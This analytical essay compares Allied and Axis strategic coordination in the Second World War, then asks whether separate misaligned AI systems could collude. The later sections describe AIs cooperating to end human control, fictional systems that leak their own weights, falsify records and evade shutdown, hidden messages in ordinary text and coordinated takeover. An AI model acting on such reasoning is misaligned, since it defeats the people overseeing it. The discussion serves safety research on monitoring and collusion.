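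Roosevelt then gave his negotiators a list of five operations to choose from, with North Africa first. On 24 July the Combined Chiefs adopted CCS 94, a paper Marshall had drafted. They would prepare for North Africa, now code-named Torch, but would not decide until 15 September, when they expected to know whether the Soviet Union could hold out. Marshall also had them record that Torch would probably rule out a landing in France in 1943. In return for accepting this more defensive strategy in Europe, the Americans could use elsewhere 15 air groups they had promised to send to Britain.

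This compromise lasted one day. Hopkins cabled Roosevelt that the plan would drift without a fixed date. Roosevelt replied on 25 July that he was delighted with the decision and wanted the landing no later than 30 October. When the Combined Chiefs met again in Washington on 30 July, Leahy and Dill thought the matter was settled, while Marshall and King said it was still open. That evening Roosevelt told the American chiefs that he, as commander-in-chief, had decided on Torch and that it now took priority over the build-up for France.

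### Where to land

The staffs then argued for five weeks about where to land, an exchange some of them called a "transatlantic essay contest". The planners in Washington wanted to land mainly at Casablanca, on the Atlantic coast, in case Spain or Germany closed the Strait of Gibraltar behind the troops. Those in London, who included many Americans, wanted to land deep inside the Mediterranean and reach Tunisia before the Germans did. General Dwight Eisenhower, whom Roosevelt and Churchill had chosen to command the operation, produced one plan on 9 August with landings on both coasts and another on 21 August that dropped Casablanca, but neither satisfied both governments.

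Roosevelt and Churchill worked out the plan for the North African landings themselves, by cable. On 3 September Roosevelt proposed landings at Casablanca, Oran and Algiers. Churchill wanted to move ten or twelve thousand men from Casablanca to the Mediterranean landings, and Roosevelt agreed to move about 5,000. Roosevelt also wanted only Americans in the first wave, because he believed the French in North Africa hated the British. Churchill doubted that this would matter much but agreed that British troops would land after the Americans at Algiers. They settled the plan on 5 September.

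In a directive of 13 August, summarised in *Strategic Planning*, the Combined Chiefs had already ordered Eisenhower to gain control of North Africa from the Atlantic to the Red Sea, together with the Allied forces in the Middle East. He commanded the operation's British army, navy and air force units as well as its American ones. The War Office in London gave General Kenneth Anderson, commander of the British First Army, a right of appeal against Eisenhower's orders, similar to the one Hitler had given Rommel. But at Eisenhower's request it limited this right to grave and exceptional cases, and Anderson had to tell Eisenhower first and give his reasons.

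The Torch troops landed in North Africa on 8 November 1942. The British had been right about Tunisia, where the Germans began to arrive the next day and held out until May 1943. Marshall had also correctly predicted that Torch would delay the invasion of France, which came only in June 1944. Meyer thinks nobody will ever know whose strategy was sounder. Sledgehammer, the proposed landing in France in 1942, would very probably have failed because too few landing craft were available.

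Roosevelt overruled his senior officers that July, as Hitler and Mussolini had done in June when they put off the attack on Malta. The Combined Chiefs did not prevent this and could not break a deadlock by a vote, but they made both sides put their reasons and shipping figures on paper. Roosevelt and Churchill therefore knew fairly well what they were choosing between, although Roosevelt still did not believe that Torch would postpone the landing in France. Once he had decided, Marshall and King provided the men and ships for an operation they had spent months opposing.

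### The Soviet Union and the Pacific

The Pacific war and the Soviet war effort lay mostly outside this system. The Joint Chiefs in Washington ran the Pacific operations against Japan and planned them largely without the British. The Soviet Union never joined the Combined Chiefs, and for most of the war it dealt with the Western allies through ambassadors and the officials who handled lend-lease supplies. According to *Organizing the High Command for World War II*, attempts to set up regular military liaison had little success.

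The leaders still exchanged their most important plans. In August 1942 Churchill flew to Moscow to tell Stalin that there would be no landing in France that year, and described Torch to him almost three months before it began. At Tehran in late 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised Stalin a landing in France the following May, and Stalin promised to launch an offensive at about the same time. Allied troops landed on 6 June 1944, and the main Soviet summer offensive began a little over two weeks later. At Yalta in February 1945 the three countries' military leaders discussed liaison and how to time their attacks. Stalin also agreed to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered, and he did so exactly three months after the surrender.

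This was little coordination for such a large war, and neither side trusted the other much. When the Polish resistance rose against the Germans in Warsaw in August 1944, Stalin refused for weeks to let Western aircraft dropping supplies land on Soviet airfields. Still, the alliance with Stalin is a fairer standard for Germany and Japan than the Combined Chiefs are, because Germany and Japan were also far apart and suspicious of each other. They could have done what Churchill did in Moscow, which required no committee.

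The Soviet Union and Japan stayed neutral towards each other until August 1945. The Americans would have liked Stalin's help against Japan earlier, but his neutrality did far less harm to their alliance than Japan's did to the Axis, because he was already fighting Germany, the enemy that the Allies had agreed to beat first.

### Cause or result

The British and Americans had advantages that no committee could have created. Their officers spoke the same language. Both governments feared Germany most, and had said so in March 1941, before the Combined Chiefs of Staff existed. Britain also depended on American supplies, so Churchill could not risk a break with Roosevelt. The British Empire received roughly $31 billion in lend-lease aid. On this view, the Combined Chiefs only gave formal structure to an existing partnership.

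Britain's dependence on the United States only partly explains their joint planning. It gave Britain a strong reason to stay in the alliance, but Britain still largely got its way in 1942. Italy depended on German coal, yet Mussolini attacked Greece against Hitler's wishes.

Earlier alliances suggest that goodwill alone is not enough to create a joint committee. In the First World War, Britain and France fought the same main enemy on the same front, yet they did not accept a supreme commander until the spring of 1918, when a German offensive threatened to split their armies. A committee does not guarantee success either. Britain and France set up a Supreme War Council in September 1939 and promised each other in March 1940 not to make a separate peace, but France signed an armistice with Germany that June.

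Most likely, the wish to cooperate came first and the Combined Chiefs made cooperation much more effective. Without them, Roosevelt and Churchill would probably still have put Germany first, but the American army and navy would have had less reason to agree with each other, and the dispute of July 1942 could more easily have ended with each country fighting its own war. In 1945 British and American leaders were unsure whether to keep the committee, according to the National WWII Museum's *Folding Up the Combined Chiefs of Staff*. It ended in 1949, the year the two countries and ten others founded NATO.

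## Why the Axis did not plan together: the explanations tested

Historians give six main explanations for why Germany, Italy and Japan never made a joint strategy: distance, incompatible aims, beliefs in racial or national supremacy, mistrust after earlier betrayals, personal rule, and each government's confidence that it could win alone. Most combine several. All six sound plausible for Germany and Japan in 1941, so they need testing against other cases. Germany and Italy were neighbours and still surprised each other. Britain and the United States also disagreed about their aims, yet they planned together. From 1943 Germany and Japan helped each other more, although neither had given up its ideology.

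### Distance

People at the time often mentioned distance. According to Labanca, Ciano said that Japan was far away while Germany was "very, very close by". On 17 January 1942, the day before the three powers signed their military agreement, Admiral Arturo Riccardi, the head of the Italian navy, said that "Japan will take care of itself".

Distance made cooperation harder. The Allies could intercept radio messages, and no Japanese leader met Hitler or Mussolini during the Pacific war. Germany and Japan also had less to plan together than neighbours would, since they shared no land front. Distance explains fairly well why they had no common commander and why so little cargo got through.

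Distance does not explain why they hid their plans from each other. Hitler did not tell Matsuoka about Barbarossa even when they met in Berlin in March 1941. Hitler and Mussolini could meet at the Brenner Pass whenever they liked, yet Mussolini still kept back the date of his attack on Greece. The British and Americans were also separated by an ocean, but they dealt with this by posting senior British officers in Washington who could speak for London. Germany and Japan also had generals and admirals in each other's capitals, but gave them no authority to make decisions.

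### Incompatible aims

In a 1970 master's thesis, *Germany's diplomatic relations with Japan 1933-1941*, Stratman argues that Germany and Japan had the same opponents but different objectives, which made coordinated policies "ultimately impossible". Dülffer thinks Germany could not have stopped treating the Soviet Union as its main enemy, because this would have meant "National Socialism without National Socialists".

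The British and Americans also had different aims. They quarrelled over Singapore, the Mediterranean and the Pacific, and according to HistoryNet's review of DiNardo's book, some historians admire the Allies for cooperating despite fundamental differences in goals and methods. But they had agreed in March 1941 to beat Germany first, so they were arguing about where and when to do it. Germany and Japan never agreed on which enemy to beat first. Countries can apparently plan together with quite different aims, but probably not without agreeing on that order.

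The German and Japanese navies are good evidence for this. Both saw the British and American fleets as their main enemy, and neither was keen on a war with the Soviet Union. Most of the practical cooperation between the two countries was between their navies.

Incompatible aims are a weaker explanation for Germany and Italy. The two had recognised each other's spheres of interest, and from June 1940 they had the same main enemy. Mussolini did want a victory without German help, which no joint plan could have given him, but that obstacle was rivalry for prestige more than a conflict over territory. Incompatible aims also cannot explain secrecy where the partners wanted the same thing. Stratman himself says that secrecy and deception kept Germany and Japan from working together effectively even when their interests "genuinely converged".

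### Racial and national supremacy

Dülffer puts much of the blame on "egotistic ideologies of supremacy". He quotes Hitler's private reaction to the fall of Singapore in February 1942. Hitler had been urging Japan to take Singapore for a year, yet he said he would rather have sent the British twenty divisions than see the Japanese rule there. In October he still regretted that these rich territories would be lost to "the white race".

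Hedinger (2017), in *The imperial nexus*, disputes part of this explanation. He finds very little evidence for the view, argued by many historians, that the Nazis thought the Japanese inferior and would sooner or later have fought them for world domination. He points to German magazines that openly celebrated the end of white rule in Asia, and to a June 1943 diary entry in which Goebbels praised Japan's war effort as more total than Germany's.

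The magazines are weak evidence of what Nazi leaders believed, because the regime had reason to flatter its ally. Goebbels's diary is better evidence, but it records admiration for Japan's war effort, which he could have felt while thinking the Japanese inferior. Dülffer's quotations are therefore more convincing on Hitler's prejudice, but they do not show that it kept him from planning with Japan. In March 1941 he ordered his armed services to share their experience generously with the Japanese, and Goeschel describes him as willing to put strategy before racial principle. Hitler also hid Barbarossa from Mussolini until the invasion was starting, so he did not need a racial motive to keep a secret from an ally.

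German contempt for allies was older than Nazism. DiNardo traces some of Germany's problems to the First World War, when German officers looked down on the Austrians, who also spoke German.

Cooperation between Germany and Japan grew after 1943 without a change of ideology, which also suggests that racism was not decisive. The Nazis did, however, apply their ideology differently in these later years. According to a workshop report on H-Soz-Kult, a German network for historians, David Motadel, who studies Muslim opponents of colonial rule in wartime Berlin, found that the Nazis became remarkably flexible about racial categories after 1943. Dülffer likewise says that the cult of Germans and Japanese as two heroic warrior peoples was strongest after both had suffered major defeats. The Nazis seem to have adapted because they needed help, which would make the military situation the more basic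 cause.

National supremacism is harder to dismiss as an explanation than racial contempt. Labanca thinks radically nationalist regimes were always going to struggle to form an effective alliance. Each government had promised its people an empire and could hardly tell them that an ally's empire had to come first for a year or two. This helps explain why Germany and Japan wasted most of 1942 arguing over the former Dutch and French colonies. But they settled that dispute in January 1943, though both were as nationalist as before.

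### Mistrust

Japan had good reason to distrust Germany after Hitler's pact with Stalin in August 1939, and more after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Dülffer stresses that both moves surprised the Japanese.

Mistrust cannot explain the first of these betrayals, because the mistrust was largely a result of it. Betrayal also did not rule out later cooperation. Japan still signed the Tripartite Pact, and Churchill told Stalin about the landings in North Africa three years after Stalin had come to terms with Hitler. Germany and Japan began to share more in 1943, when each had more grievances against the other than ever.

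Mistrust made the other problems worse. Each time one partner surprised an ally, the ally had an excuse to do the same, and both Mussolini and Toyoda used it.

### Personal rule and weak staffs

DiNardo emphasises how the Germans ran their war. According to HistoryNet's review, he finds that German officers had little training in fighting alongside allies, and that the army and navy had coordinated badly since the First World War. Hitler's personality made this worse. Germany also had no staff that could make an agreement with an ally binding on all its armed services.

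Japan had the same weakness for a different reason. It had no dictator, and its prime minister could not give orders to the army or the navy, which wanted different wars. Labanca writes that Italy's armed forces were preparing for different wars, which they did not always coordinate with one another.

Labanca also describes a sensible agreement that the Italian navy hoped to reach with Japan in 1936 and 1937. The Japanese fleet would tie down the British in the Indian Ocean while the Italian army attacked in North Africa. In late 1938 Japanese and Italian naval officers listed questions for their general staffs to settle, including mutual supply, intelligence and common codes, but the talks then lapsed. The officers had seen what a joint strategy would involve, but they could not commit their governments to one.

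But personal rule does not make coordination impossible. Stalin ruled more absolutely than Mussolini, yet he attacked in June 1944 and August 1945 roughly as he had promised the Western allies. Roosevelt overruled his service chiefs in July 1942, and they carried out his decision. The lack of proper staffs explains why Hitler and Mussolini could drop the Malta plan so easily after agreeing on it, but not why they had never set up a joint staff. A dictator could have done that simply by ordering it, if he had thought he needed one.

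### Confidence in winning alone

At the moments that mattered most, each power thought it did not need the others. In Dülffer's view this was why German leaders hid Barbarossa from the Japanese, and it was one of Mussolini's reasons for turning down German tanks in 1940. The Japanese were less confident, since they were counting on Germany to win in Europe, but they thought they could conquer Southeast Asia without help.

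This explanation fits the comparisons best. It accounts for why Germany and Italy did not plan together even though they were close to each other and had the same enemy. It also fits the timing of requests for help. The Italians asked for a German armoured division within weeks of their defeat in Egypt, and Germany seriously renewed its appeal for a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union after Stalingrad. Britain, by contrast, had known since the summer of 1940 that it could not defeat Germany alone.

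The explanation that the Axis powers were too confident to plan together has two difficulties. First, Hitler asked Japan to join the war against the Soviet Union in July 1941, when he was about as confident as he ever was. Dülffer answers that Hitler was already thinking about the next war, against Britain and the United States, for which he did want Japan. Second, the British and Americans kept planning together in 1944 and 1945, when they were plainly winning. Confidence probably does the most harm before allies have set up institutions for working together. Once the Combined Chiefs of Staff existed, with their committees and shipping tables, it would have taken some effort to stop using them.

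No single explanation covers all three powers. For Germany and Italy, overconfidence and Mussolini's wish for a victory of his own seem to have mattered most, and without a joint staff, nobody could correct them. Germany and Japan also disagreed about which enemy came first. Racism and past betrayals made both relationships more unpleasant, but cooperation could still grow.

### Abandonment and entrapment

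These problems are not peculiar to the Axis. The political scientist Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two fears that allies have about each other. Abandonment means that an ally fails to keep its promise of support. Entrapment means that an ally drags its partner into a conflict over interests the partner does not share. (Snyder credits both ideas to another political scientist, Michael Mandelbaum.)

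Reducing one fear usually increases the other. If a government promises firm support, its ally has less reason to leave but may behave more aggressively because it can count on help. If the government keeps its promise vague, it can restrain the ally by threatening to stay out, but the ally may then look for other allies. Snyder thinks this dilemma is more severe when there are several great powers, as in 1940, than when there are two.

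Both fears existed within the Axis. The Japanese navy feared entrapment in a German-American war, and Matsuoka used the secret letters he exchanged with Ott to calm that fear. Fourteen months later, when Japan was about to attack the United States, it feared abandonment and so asked Germany for a treaty ruling out a separate peace.

Snyder's ideas may also explain why the Axis powers surprised one another so often. Telling an ally about an attack in advance gives it a chance to object and to threaten to withhold help, whereas afterwards it can only decide whether to join in. Mussolini knew that Hitler did not want a war in the Balkans, so he had a reason to keep the date of his attack to himself. But each surprise gave the other partners more reason to fear entrapment, and so to keep their own promises vague.

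The theory needs adjusting to fit this case. Snyder assumes for simplicity that no state is aggressive, though none can be sure about the others, and he leaves out domestic politics. His book *Alliance politics*, which develops the same dilemma, draws on cases from 1879 to 1914. In 1940 Germany, Italy and Japan were all planning conquests, so they worried less than the states in Snyder's model about losing protection and more about missing an opportunity.

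### A game about trust

A simple game shows how much trust a joint plan requires. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a deer only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the deer is worth more than the hare, but a hunter who stays when the other leaves gets nothing.

The same numbers apply to two allies, each of which can commit its forces to a joint plan or fight its own war. The table shows the payoffs for the power choosing between the two rows.

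| | Ally acts jointly | Ally acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Act jointly | 4 | 0 |
| Act alone | 3 | 3 |

Suppose this power thinks its ally will act jointly with probability *p*. Acting jointly then yields 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p*, on average, while acting alone yields 3 whatever the ally does. Joint action is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is at least 3/4. A power that has no idea what its ally will do, and puts the chance at one half, expects only 2 from joint action and should fight alone, even though both would be better off acting together.

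Both outcomes are stable, because neither ally has a reason to change if each expects the other to act jointly, or if each expects the other to act alone. Skyrms points out that rational choice theory does little to explain how players get from the worse outcome to the better one, because each would first have to change what it expects the other to do.

The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them shows how some of the explanations fit together:

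- A power that is sure of victory thinks acting alone is worth nearly as much as acting jointly. If it puts the value at 3.8, it needs to be 95 per cent sure of its ally. This is roughly Germany's position in the spring of 1941.
- A power that is losing gets much less from acting alone. If the value falls to 1, a 25 per cent chance is enough. So Germany and Japan could cooperate more after 1943 without trusting each other any more than before.
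- Some kinds of joint action cost little if the ally lets one down. If the 0 in the table becomes a 2, the required probability falls to one half. Shipping rubber was a risk of this sort, whereas opening a new front in Siberia was not.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, makes a similar point about a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to cheat even a partner who cooperates. He finds that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

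A third ally makes cooperation harder. If the plan works only when all three take part, each power must be 75 per cent sure that both of the others will. If it treats their decisions as independent and trusts them equally, it must be about 87 per cent sure of each.

The game also separates mistrust from incompatible aims. It assumes that both allies prefer the joint plan if it works. In the summer of 1941 Japan's leaders may have thought that even a successful attack on the Soviet Union would bring them less than the oil of the Dutch East Indies. In that case Japan's payoff from the joint plan should be 2 instead of 4, and Japan should have refused even if it had fully trusted Hitler. Better consultation could have raised *p*, but it would not have changed what Japan stood to gain from a successful attack.

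### Was the alliance hollow?

Historians disagree about how to judge an alliance that had no joint strategy. Hedinger lists unflattering names that earlier writers gave it, including "paper tiger" and "spineless alliance". Johanna Menzel Meskill, who reconstructed the secret Ott-Matsuoka letters, titled her 1966 book *Hitler and Japan: The Hollow Alliance*. The German title of an essay by Bernd Martin means roughly "The Semblance of an Alliance". DiNardo called the Axis a "sandcastle". Dülffer is more measured, but he too concludes that the three powers never achieved a common strategy.

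Goeschel thinks that display held the alliance together, and that none of the partners could stop taking part in the ceremonies, anniversaries and exchanges of telegrams without losing credibility. Hedinger puts more weight on what the three wanted. They admired one another's conquests, hoped to replace the British Empire with empires of their own, and created opportunities for one another. Hedinger therefore thinks that the alliance's importance should not be judged only by how much its members cooperated.

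These accounts are largely compatible, because an alliance can last for years and frighten its enemies without a joint plan. Meskill, Martin and DiNardo mostly ask whether the Axis powers fought the war together, which they did not. Goeschel and Hedinger ask why the alliance lasted and why other countries feared it.

Public displays of Axis unity sometimes had to hide the lack of a joint plan. Goeschel reports that before the Tripartite Pact's first anniversary in 1941, a German foreign ministry official told the press to stress the three countries' traditional friendship and avoid mentioning that they were not fighting a common war. At the second anniversary, Ribbentrop attacked Roosevelt and Churchill at length but left out Stalin because Japan was at peace with the Soviet Union.

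Other claims do conflict. Hedinger and Dülffer disagree about race. Hedinger also rejects the view that Japan was seriously considering leaving the Tripartite Pact during its 1941 talks with Washington, citing an order in which Togo forbade his negotiators to offer withdrawal. The order is good evidence for November, when Togo was foreign minister, but weaker evidence for the spring and summer.

Fear of the enemy was probably a stronger reason to stay in the alliance than the display that Goeschel claims held it together, though the ceremonies may well have made leaving more embarrassing. By 1943 Germany and Japan had few alternatives, because the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender from both. Italy had taken part in the same ceremonies for years and still left once a new government saw a way out. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without warning Japan, and the Japanese government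 suspended the pact.

The Indian Ocean is another exception to the idea of a hollow alliance. Goeschel calls it the only war zone in which Germany and Japan cooperated directly in battle. But this cooperation came late and involved a small part of each navy, so it hardly changes the conclusion that the Axis had no joint strategy. Historians may still find more cooperation, since according to the workshop report on H-Soz-Kult, actual cooperation among the Axis powers remained under-explored.

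### Separate attacks, divided enemies

The three powers also helped one another without planning to. Dülffer calls their wars separate but "mutually enforcing", because each made the enemy divide its forces. Japan could move into Southeast Asia only after Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands and weakened Britain. Mussolini also needed the German victories to begin his parallel war. After December 1941 Germany benefited in turn, because the Americans sent many ships and troops to the Pacific despite their agreement to defeat Germany first.

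British planners had seen this danger early. At the start of 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on defence policy, warned that strong military powers threatened both ends of the Empire and that Italy had made the route between them unsafe. Hedinger quotes the warning as evidence that the British took the alliance seriously. It also shows that the three powers did not have to coordinate to be a problem for Britain, because the Royal Navy could not send the same battleship to both Singapore and the Mediterranean.

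Hitler counted on this effect when he declared war on the United States. According to Dülffer, he thought the Americans would probably beat Japan if it were their only enemy, and would then be free to turn on Germany. A war in two oceans would split American and British forces. This was a strategic idea about the alliance as a whole, but it required very little consultation because Germany and Japan only had to keep fighting the same enemies at the same time.

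Uncoordinated attacks divide an enemy only by luck. The Japanese carrier raid into the Indian Ocean, for example, came at the wrong time to help Rommel. Japan's neutrality towards the Soviet Union helped Stalin, who could move troops west. New attacks also brought in new enemies, including the Soviet Union and the United States by the end of 1941.

Dülffer thinks that the separate wars made the Axis's relative success up to 1942 possible and later delayed its defeat, because the Allies had to beat several opponents in different parts of the world. But he does not credit the alliance or its diplomacy with this. Germany, Italy and Japan would have divided their enemies in much the same way if they had gone to war at the same time without signing anything.

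## Whether separate misaligned AI systems could coordinate: the arguments

Germany, Italy and Japan had common enemies but did not plan together. AI safety researchers ask whether separate misaligned AI systems could coordinate. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If several such systems exist, and their goals conflict with one another's as well as with ours, they might unite against people, fight each other, or side with people against the other systems.

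Whether AI systems could coordinate matters for safety methods in which one system checks another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, mention debate, in which two models argue against each other, and oversight, in which one model watches another. Both can fail if the models collude, meaning they coordinate against the interests of the people they should serve.

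There is little formal work on AI systems whose goals conflict with each other's as well as with ours. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that two misaligned systems would collude, or that one would move against humans first to get ahead of the other, but leaves the analysis to future research. Most of the arguments come from essays, talks and online discussions.

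### A shared interest in removing human control

People can switch an AI system off, retrain it or deny it computing power. These actions would hinder almost any misaligned system with long-term goals, so such systems could all gain from ending human control. Two systems with incompatible goals could work together to end it and divide the resources afterwards.

Some people hope to prevent misaligned AI systems from coordinating by playing them off against each other. Systems that do not share our goals probably do not share one another's either, so people could reward each of them for reporting the others. The usual objection is that if twenty systems much cleverer than us would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way, whatever incentives we arrange. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain how they would do it. Germany and Japan might also have done better by cooperating,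 yet they never formed a joint strategy.

A more concrete argument is that rival AI systems could negotiate with each other more easily than people could negotiate with them. Suppose a small tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers off against each other. The tribe meets each power now and then, while the two powers' diplomats meet constantly. The diplomats find out what the tribe has offered, make each other better offers and reach a deal without it. Rival AI systems could likewise exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one. Critics answer that colonial powers fought each other for centuries, and that some native peoples did better than their neighbours by choosing the right ally. Both points are true, but most colonised peoples still lost their land.

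Playing the systems off against each other looks more promising if some of them are partly aligned, because those would have their own reason to side with people. But the misaligned systems might then form a bloc against the partly aligned ones.

### Trading and merging

AI systems that agreed to cooperate would still need to ensure that each kept the agreement. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing what the other side knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the people inside a company do not always act in its interest. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could jointly create a third system. If that system were built to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals, it would presumably have no staff with interests of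 their own.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario by AI forecasters, includes a merger of this kind. An American system called Agent-4 expects its developer to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese system, Deep-1, talks to the copy without its developer's knowledge. To make sure neither betrays the other, they combine hundreds of thousands of instances of both into one entity.

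Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that a similar deal in an earlier scenario, AI 2027, would work. The weaker system could not check whether the stronger one was building their joint successor honestly. Both systems' values would also be tangled up with everything else in their networks, and Gatlen estimates, by intuition, about a 90 per cent chance that extracting and transplanting them would take more than a year. In the meantime, the overseers might become suspicious, or somebody might build a more capable system.

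Gatlen suggests the two systems might prefer to draw lots, with the loser deleted. The table gives Gatlen's illustrative odds for fighting and for an honest draw. The last column adds the outcome if the stronger system refuses to accept a loss and fights at the original odds.

| Result | They fight | Honest draw | Stronger system cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system takes control | 40% | 80% | 88% |
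| Weaker system takes control | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% | 10% |

An honest draw doubles each side's chance of control. But if the stronger system cheats, the weaker one has only a 2 per cent chance, so a weaker system that expects cheating does better to fight at once. Gatlen notes that the draw would need a more powerful third party to enforce it, and that none exists.

### Prediction through similarity

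Some AI systems might cooperate without communicating. Suppose the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each tempted to cheat (or "defect"), are exact copies of one program, with the same inputs and no randomness. They must make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and neither can exploit the other. A copy that takes this into account cooperates, because mutual cooperation is better for both.

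Some writers extend this argument to systems of different origin. They reason that some action best serves a given goal in a given situation, so systems should reason more alike as they improve. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. Systems and people could not predict each other this way, so people would be excluded from the deal.

The argument for coordination is much less convincing for separate systems than for exact copies. Two systems can both reason perfectly and still disagree about how to divide what they win. One may also correctly predict that the other will defect. The questioner in the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that people's upbringings are even more alike than AIs' training, yet people often fail to cooperate.

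Another participant asked what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann were doing the world's work and decided that they should be in charge. The same participant doubted that the copies would decide anything together, and expected most of them to side with the people who had made them or worked with them. That is only a guess, and copies of an AI model may be more alike than the von Neumann copies would be. A developer can run millions of copies of a model and retrain them all at once, so they need not diverge as people do.

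### Reading each other's code

Two programs that can read each other's code have another way to establish trust, which researchers study in open-source game theory. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so changing a single character can prevent cooperation.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a less fragile program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, and otherwise defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

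Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. The proof system can prove that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the proof both copies are searching for exists.

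The opposite design, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two CUPODs with a high enough limit on proof length each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though the design sounds friendlier. With a limit of ten characters, a CUPOD will cooperate even with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is longer than that. Code inspection can produce cooperation between programs with opposed interests, but the result depends on details that their designers could easily misjudge.

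Real systems would rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, based, for example, on test questions or a shared model family. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, greater transparency allowed more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged when the more successful programs spread.

These results concern short programs or abstract models of programs. A large AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, and in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* the questioner compares reading them to people coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best language models scored more than 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about programs in such games, but that is much easier than predicting another language model's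 behaviour from its weights. If future systems learn to do this, human overseers could probably use the same techniques to look for misalignment. The overseers would have an advantage, because a developer can inspect its own model at any time and has strong reasons to hide the weights from its rivals.

### Simultaneous failures

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2023) describes how many AI systems could turn on people at about the same time without making a deal. In his scenario, AI systems write most of the code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves, the others stop it or alert people, so no system gains by misbehaving and they all behave well.

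The danger arises if the most capable systems share a flaw, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways. If they could take over by acting together, each would have reason to join in only if it expected the others to. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. The situation is stable if nobody rebels, because the others would crush anyone who did, and it is also stable if everybody rebels. The game about two hunters in the discussion of the Axis has the same structure.

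A shock such as a war could move the systems from one situation to the other by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. People could also lose control gradually, if a few systems misbehave, the world becomes more chaotic, and other systems conclude that people are losing and join in. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start this process.

Christiano also worries that if people respond to early failures by punishing each small act of sabotage in training, the systems may learn either not to sabotage anything or to wait until they can do something too large for people to correct. Christiano thinks such outcomes are not very likely, with a probability in the tens of per cent, and expects experiments to give clear warning if the problem is real.

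This argument assumes less than the other arguments do, because the systems don't have to trust each other or agree beforehand on how to divide the gains. But they do need similar flaws and similar estimates of when people are losing control. A system that joins too early exposes itself, and people may then discover the same flaw in the rest.

### Conditions for collusion

Sceptics dispute the assumption that several very capable AI systems would inevitably act as one. Whether the systems collude depends on circumstances, many of which developers choose. The table lists the main circumstances.

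| Feature | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems needed | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Training and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Few, restricted channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

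Developers often have practical reasons to choose the arrangements in the last column. For example, they can get better answers by asking several different models and having others check the answers for mistakes. They can also clear a system's memory after each task, so that it cannot build up an understanding with another system. The sceptics claim only that some arrangements of powerful but untrustworthy systems would prevent collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute them.

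Such examples still matter to anyone designing these systems. Many models will work on the internet, where it is hard to restrict their messages. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they share a great deal of knowledge. Two systems could also hide messages in ordinary writing, for instance through odd word choices. A system meant to catch other systems deceiving people has to be good at thinking about deception, which might make it more dangerous itself.

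If an AI system refuses to collude and informs on another system instead, its report is useful only if people can tell whether to believe it. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which the US government has Agent-4 and a rival developer's model, Elara-3, examine each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but a copy of it has already reached China.

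### Slightly better than human coordination

Supporters of another objection agree that AI systems will eventually coordinate far better than people, but they expect this ability to grow gradually and not to follow automatically from greater intelligence. They think people will probably hand over control of the world when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans do, so people would never have to deal with a perfectly united bloc while still in charge. Until then, even powerful systems with different goals might prefer law and trade to war, because these usually take fewer resources.

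The weak point in this argument is that coordination can be dangerous even when it is far from perfect. People with conflicting ambitions have often carried out coups together. The AI systems inside one company may also come from a single training run, in which case they might act together without being especially good at negotiating with unrelated systems.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that cooperation will develop with practice. Competition can favour cooperative behaviour, but only under conditions that AI deployment often violates. AI systems frequently deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain a system or release it in a form that hides who is accountable for it. This makes it hard for a system to earn a reputation for keeping its word. That is bad for people who want to make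 deals with AI systems, but it should also make it harder for the systems to conspire.

### Bargaining failure

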